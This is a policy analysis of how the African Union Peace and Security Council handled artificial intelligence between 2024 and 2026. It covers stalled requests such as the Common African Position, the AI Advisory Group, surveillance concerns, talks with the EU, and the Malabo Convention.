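The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan security officials get into Bobi Wine's messages. Huawei and the Ugandan government denied it. That year, Amnesty International found traces of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, in attacks on two Moroccan human rights defenders. Morocco denied using it. Forensic analysts can often identify the spyware on a phone with some confidence, but they usually have to infer which government used it from who the targets are and who could have bought it.

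Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2017 that Ethiopia had targeted dissidents abroad with spyware from the Israeli company Cyberbit. The group had earlier linked Ethiopia to spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. An Ethiopian embassy spokesman denied the Hacking Team allegation, saying the government had no reason to use such products. These events predate Abiy Ahmed becoming prime minister in 2018, so they are weak evidence of how his government uses AI.

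ENA gives no details of the "data-driven systems" for public safety that Hirut cited in April. The phrase could refer to a map of road accidents or a facial recognition network. Ethiopia adopted a data protection law in 2024, which is a safeguard if officials apply it to the police. Journalists and civil society groups are the most likely to discover that a policing system is being misused, but Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Ethiopia* (2026) says the government intensified its crackdown on independent media and civil society in 2025, before elections planned for 2026.

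A government can also find its critics without any of these tools. Tombe and Kilungu describe the aftermath of Kenya's 2024 tax protests, when the national human rights commission recorded 82 detentions and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025. The authorities faced accusations of abducting online critics. Many people post under their own names, so banning facial recognition would not have protected all of these critics. They also needed courts that could order the police to say where a detainee was.

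### Why general wording may suit Council members

The April debate was closed, so the ministers' reasons for not naming weapons can only be inferred. The Africa Center lists Nigeria, Algeria, Ethiopia and Morocco as Africa's four biggest drone buyers, with 56 acquisitions between them, and all four sat on the Council. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was stepping up its air war, Somalia's government relied on foreign strikes, and Uganda had bought facial recognition. If the ministers had mentioned drone strikes on civilians or cameras at protests, they would have raised questions about several of the governments that had to approve the wording.

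Some evidence suggests otherwise. Nigeria and Morocco were also on the Council in June 2024, when it asked for frameworks on military AI and cited human rights law twice. Algeria is the second-biggest buyer but wants a binding agreement. The drafters may also have thought, reasonably, that piloted drones did not belong in a text about AI.

Algeria's position makes more sense if the government treats autonomous weapons and piloted drones separately. A ban on autonomous weapons would barely affect most African armies today, because few are known to have any, and it would restrain richer rivals. Rules on piloted drones, however, would restrict weapons these armies already use. The Council could start without taking away any weapons by asking each member to investigate reports that its own strikes killed civilians and to publish the findings.

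## Whether the Council's decisions on AI are carried out

Between June 2024 and April 2026, the Council made at least nine substantial requests on AI. By the April meeting, the Commission had fully met one of them, by setting up the AI Advisory Group.

### What a decision obliges states and the Commission to do

Under Article 7 of its protocol, the Council acts on behalf of all member states, so a binding decision applies to every state that has ratified the protocol, including those without a seat on the Council. The protocol sets no penalty for ignoring a decision. Article 23 of the Constitutive Act, the AU's founding treaty, allows the Assembly of heads of state to impose political and economic sanctions on a state that does not comply with AU decisions, but the Assembly seems unlikely to do so over a late AI strategy.

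The Council addressed most of its AI requests to the Commission, which is the AU's secretariat and has no sovereign right to refuse. Article 10 makes the Commission's chairperson responsible for following up Council decisions and preparing the reports the Council needs. But the Commission can lack the staff or money to carry out a request, and the Council can't supply either, because the AU's budget goes through the Executive Council and the Assembly.

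Completing a study also achieves less than carrying out a binding decision, which changes something in the country that does so. The Commission delivers its study to the Council, and no government has to act on it.

The Council's decisions take effect fastest when it can carry them out by itself. On 30 April 2025 it reviewed Gabon's political transition and immediately lifted its sanctions on the country, according to the African Union's *Peace Dividends* (2025), a departmental newsletter. The Council cannot carry out any of its AI requests by itself.

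### Nine requests in three communiqués

The African Union Peace and Security Council made the first four requests in the table in June 2024 and the other five at its ministerial meeting in March 2025. Amani Africa set out the decisions of the March meeting in its digest for that month.

| Request | June 2024 | March 2025 | April 2026 | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive study | Asked | Left out | Repeated | Unfinished in April 2026 |
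| Reports every six months | Asked | Left out | Softened to "periodic" | No report acknowledged in April 2026 |
| AI Advisory Group | Asked | Welcomed | Welcomed | At work since March 2025 |
| Common African Position | Asked | Repeated | Repeated | Unfinished in April 2026 |
| African Charter on AI | – | Asked | Softened to "frameworks/charter" | Nobody assigned to draft it in April 2026 |
| AU watch centre | – | Asked | Left out | Commission and Advisory Group to monitor AI instead |
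| African forum on AI | – | Asked | Left out | Assembly chose an annual AI conference in February 2026 |
| African Fund for AI | – | Asked | Repeated | Not established by April 2026 |
| Centre of Excellence | – | Asked | Softened to exploring one | No decision to create it by April 2026 |

The Commission created the Advisory Group in under nine months. To do so, it had to choose members and call a meeting, but governments did not have to agree on anything difficult.

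The study should not have needed much agreement between governments either, yet it was unfinished after 22 months. The Council had already asked for a comprehensive study of emerging technologies and new media, with policy options, in August 2022. Amani Africa described the Council's earlier decisions on the subject as still pending in March 2025.

That month the ministers did not mention the AI study. Amani Africa warned that leaving out earlier requests, without any sign of a change in policy, would make them harder to follow up. The study reappeared in April 2026, so the watch centre and the forum could too. In the meantime, Commission officials can't tell from the communiqués whether to keep working on the centre and the forum. The 2025 ministers also wanted a Pan-African Academy for AI and an annual conclave to consolidate Africa's influence on global AI rules, but the 2026 ministers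 mentioned neither.

The Commission should have sent the Council three six-monthly reports before the April meeting, in December 2024, June 2025 and December 2025. The Council acknowledged none of them in its communiqué, though the Commission may have reported privately. Under the new wording, reports are "periodic", which could mean every six months or every three years, so it would be hard to call any report late.

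The delay to the Common African Position has probably done more harm. The ambassadors asked for it "expeditiously" in June 2024, with the UN's Summit of the Future in mind. Three months later the summit adopted a Global Digital Compact with a section on AI, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. African diplomats could still coordinate through the African Group in New York, but they lacked the agreed text the Council had wanted them to use.

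An African charter would take longer still. The AU's existing charters are treaties, so governments would have to negotiate one and then ratify it. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance took five years from adoption to entry into force. The ministers may therefore have been sensible to stop pressing for a charter while they had no common position to base it on, though they did not give that as their reason.

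### The AI Advisory Group

The group first met on 6 March 2025. According to the African Union, the group's members represent the continent's five regions: Arielle Kitio Tsamo (Central), Kennedy Javuru (Eastern), Ahmed Abdel Fattah (Northern), Ntando Sipho Tembo (Southern) and Samson Itodo (Western). Itodo and Javuru had briefed the Council at the June 2024 session where it asked for the group.

TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* puts the membership at nine. The larger number may include institutions, because the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes a body of regional representatives, AU departments, and partners from the UN and think tanks. The Council's secretariat serves the group, which is supposed to report every six months. Members serve a four-year term that the Commission can renew.

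It is less clear when the term ends. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* gives the group's mandate as 2024 to 2028, which would mean at least half of it had passed by December 2026. A four-year term counted from the first meeting would end in March 2029.

The group is to help bring AI into peacebuilding, elections, cybersecurity and early warning, and to advise on military ethics and misinformation. Youssouf (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Peace, Security and Governance in Africa*, wanted it to give technical support on regulation, counter-terrorism, international cooperation, training and the monitoring of AI's effects on society. In March 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council added the task of making sure the common position covered issues relating to women. Nine experts would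 struggle to do all this even if they worked full time, and Itodo also runs the civic group Yiaga Africa.

When the group met in Nairobi in December 2025, it discussed emerging AI trends and its future plans, "including the development of a Common African Position", according to Amani Africa. The position was therefore still at the planning stage a year and a half after the Council had asked for it. Four months later the ministers noted progress on a policy brief about AI, peace, security and governance. Such a brief can give governments a starting point for negotiation, but experts can write one without asking any government to accept it. Even at the eight-month pace of the cyberspace position, a draft on AI completed in January 2027 would not be ready for adoption until around September.

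### The talks with the European Union

The Council's most prominent discussion of AI after April was at a retreat with the European Union's Political and Security Committee, which opened in Addis Ababa on 5 November 2026. The committee is made up of the ambassadors who handle foreign and security policy in Brussels. allAfrica reports that Antonin Bieke of Côte d'Ivoire and Lene Mandel Vensild, the committee's permanent chair, presided. AI governance in relation to peace and security was one of four subjects, along with maritime security, terrorism, and the women, peace and security agenda.

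AI was a new topic compared with the previous retreat, in October 2025. That retreat dealt with peace support operations, maritime security and hybrid threats, according to the *Joint Communiqué* published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Council and the EU's Political and Security Committee then held their 17th annual consultative meeting on 6 November 2026, which produced the EEAS's *Joint Communiqué* (2026). Such a joint text is not guaranteed. Amani Africa's *16th annual joint consultative meeting between the EUPSC and AU PSC* (2025) reports that the two bodies failed to adopt one for three consecutive years.

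The EU's detailed AI law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which limits the advantage it gives the EU's ambassadors in such talks. On targeting software, for example, neither side had a ready-made rule to offer the other.

European money could help the AU finish its common position on AI, as German and British money did with its common position on cyberspace. But accepting it would be awkward, because the April communiqué calls for African control over AI and a funder may expect some influence over the text. The AU could reduce that risk by accepting money for travel and translation and having only African experts draft the text.

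Separately, the AU and EU are cooperating on civilian AI. On 26 October they held an online event on AI in scientific research, where participants discussed data, research infrastructure and skills, according to The Brussels Times' *AU–EU partnership targets AI for tackling health, food security, and sustainability* (2026). Much of that could help security work, since a forecasting office also needs reliable data and trained staff.

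### Other requests that stalled

The Council's request for an AI study is recent compared with its request for a study on climate change. In May 2018 it asked the Commission to study how climate change affects peace and security. It asked the Commission to speed up work on the study or a related risk assessment in November 2021, April 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. Amani Africa records that the Council asked the Commission to speed up again in March 2025, almost seven years after the first request.

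The climate study shows how a research task can turn into a negotiation. The Council told the Commission to consider contributions from every member state, Africa's climate negotiators and the regional economic communities. Amani Africa also reports that some governments were sceptical of the planned common position on climate because they thought it too ambitious or too far from their own priorities. An AI study that discussed police surveillance or arms purchases could easily meet similar objections. In May 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council was still referring to the call for a climate position, and members wanted faster work on a climate and security framework, according to the African Union's *Peace Dividends* (2026).

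Two examples from April 2026 are unrelated to research. A manual adopted in July 2025 provides for quarterly briefings from the African members of the UN Security Council, but Amani Africa notes that the April briefing was only the second since then. Also in April, the Council asked the Panel of the Wise, a group of senior African mediators, to review what had become of the recommendations from an inquiry into the Rwandan genocide. It had made the same request in 2024 and 2025, but worded it in 2026 as if it were new.

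Amani Africa looks for decisions that need following up, so its lists are less likely to include successes, and these cases can't show how often the Council's decisions are not carried out. Still, they weaken the argument that the AI work is slow because the subject is new.

Staffing is part of the explanation. The Institute for Security Studies finds that crisis response overshadows conflict prevention and policy foresight in the department for political affairs, peace and security. Officials there who can't do both will presumably put a war in Sudan ahead of a chapter on machine learning. Funding has also become scarcer. Amani Africa, discussing the climate work, pointed to European funders scaling back and to deep American aid cuts.

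The Council knows that it has a problem getting its decisions carried out. Its Committee of Experts held workshops on carrying out and monitoring decisions in March 2025 and March 2026. Less than three weeks after the second workshop ended, the ministers issued their AI communiqué, which had no deadlines. A one-page list of pending requests, with an official, a date and a cost for each, would probably have helped more than a second workshop.

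### Overlapping bodies

The AU already had technology advisers when the Council asked for its own. In December 2016 the Commission's chairperson, Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, appointed ten experts to a High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), according to the panel's *AI Roadmap for Africa*. The panel focuses on economic development, but its advice also covers regulation and ethics, as the Advisory Group's does.

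Other AU bodies have produced or begun their own work on AI. Amani Africa lists a white paper from the development agency AUDA-NEPAD, the Continental AI Strategy, an African Digital Compact, and a study of AI and human rights by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The ministers acknowledged none of these in March 2025.

Smart Africa, the alliance that helped organize the Kigali declaration, is not an AU organ, though the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy sits on its board with 42 heads of state. The board set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to 35Nord's press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). A company or foreign government seeking Africa's view on AI could now reasonably approach the Advisory Group, the emerging technologies panel, Smart Africa or Abiy Ahmed's office as AU champion.

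Some of this overlap is harmless, because human rights lawyers and infrastructure planners ask different questions, and a second group may catch what the first missed. It becomes a problem when two bodies give conflicting advice, or when each waits for the other to act. The human rights study could save the Advisory Group months of work on surveillance, if the group uses it. Dersso and Habu want a single AU-wide framework, but the ministers did not decide in April which body should write one.

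### The Malabo Convention

AU states have been slow to ratify the Malabo Convention, which turns common rules on technology into binding law. It dates from 2014 and took nine years to collect the 15 ratifications it needed. By mid-2025, only 17 of the 55 AU states had ratified it, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation*, a summary of an AU session at a UN internet conference. That was a gain of two in roughly two years.

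The convention covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. It predates today's AI systems, but parts of it apply to them. Under Article 14, for instance, a decision that seriously affects someone may not be based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of that person. A citizen could invoke that rule against a fully automated refusal of a loan or a permit. The convention does not bind governments that have not ratified it.

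The Council's repeated appeals for ratification might carry more weight if more of its own members had responded. Of the 15 states whose ratifications brought the convention into force, only Côte d'Ivoire sat on the Council in April 2026. In its March 2026 communiqué on women and AI, the Council called the convention critically important but did not ask states to ratify it.

Ratification is an imperfect measure of protection. Nigeria and South Africa were not among those 15 states, yet both have national data protection laws. A country can also ratify the convention and then fail to fund a regulator. But governments that have gone 12 years without ratifying a fairly conventional treaty on data and cybercrime are unlikely to ratify a stricter one on AI quickly.

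### Whether slow agreement is still useful

The Institute for Security Studies reports that some policymakers and experts argue the AU is trying to regulate technology that Africa neither owns nor has sovereignty over. On this view, even a finished common position would change little, because the companies and governments that build the systems could ignore it.

The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at the University of Cambridge, counters that the AU treats missing infrastructure as a reason to act, and uses strategies and ethical declarations to mobilize resources and build institutions. This argument has some merit, because African governments do not need to own a model to set conditions for buying it, and agreed conditions would give a small ministry a better starting point in negotiations with a large supplier. But the Bennett School also traces the AU's idea of a common stance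 on AI to 2019, and seven years is a long time to spend using such a stance to attract resources.

People who argue for patience can cite the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, the AU's common position on reform of the UN Security Council, though it is better evidence that a common position can last than that it gets results. It demands at least two permanent African seats, with the same veto as other permanent members, and five non-permanent seats. African governments have kept to it for more than two decades. It has influenced the debate, and in 2024 UN members promised to treat Africa as a special case in any reform, but Africa still has no permanent seat.

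The demand for seats was also fairly easy to agree on, because outsiders would have to make the concessions and African governments could put off the hard question of which countries would fill the seats. Similarly, in February 2026 the Assembly decided to recognize slavery, deportation and colonization as crimes against humanity and genocide. However important, that decision does not require any African government to change how it treats its own citizens. A position on AI could follow the same pattern, with firm demands for computing power and seats in global forums but very little about facial recognition.

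Arms control offers a more encouraging precedent. African leaders called for a continent free of nuclear weapons in 1964, opened the Treaty of Pelindaba for signature in 1996 and brought it into force in 2009. The treaty binds African governments themselves. It helped that South Africa had already dismantled its bombs and no other state on the continent had any. Autonomous weapons are in a somewhat similar position now, but that could change in much less than the 45 years it took to bring the nuclear treaty into force.

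The cyberspace position is probably the defenders' best evidence, because governments finished it quickly and it limits what African states may do to one another. It suggests that the AU can produce a serious text when it has a named drafter, money for meetings and a working group open to every government. For AI, the Council could name a drafter and set up such a working group without waiting for the fund or the Centre of Excellence.

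A finished position would also be useful immediately. According to Amani Africa, the Council told the Commission in April 2026 to compile a matrix of Common African Positions for the African members of the UN Security Council, with an annual plan for getting those positions into UN resolutions. Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo sat on both councils that year. If the matrix included a position on AI, their diplomats could propose wording on military AI in New York without first asking the AU what its members would accept.
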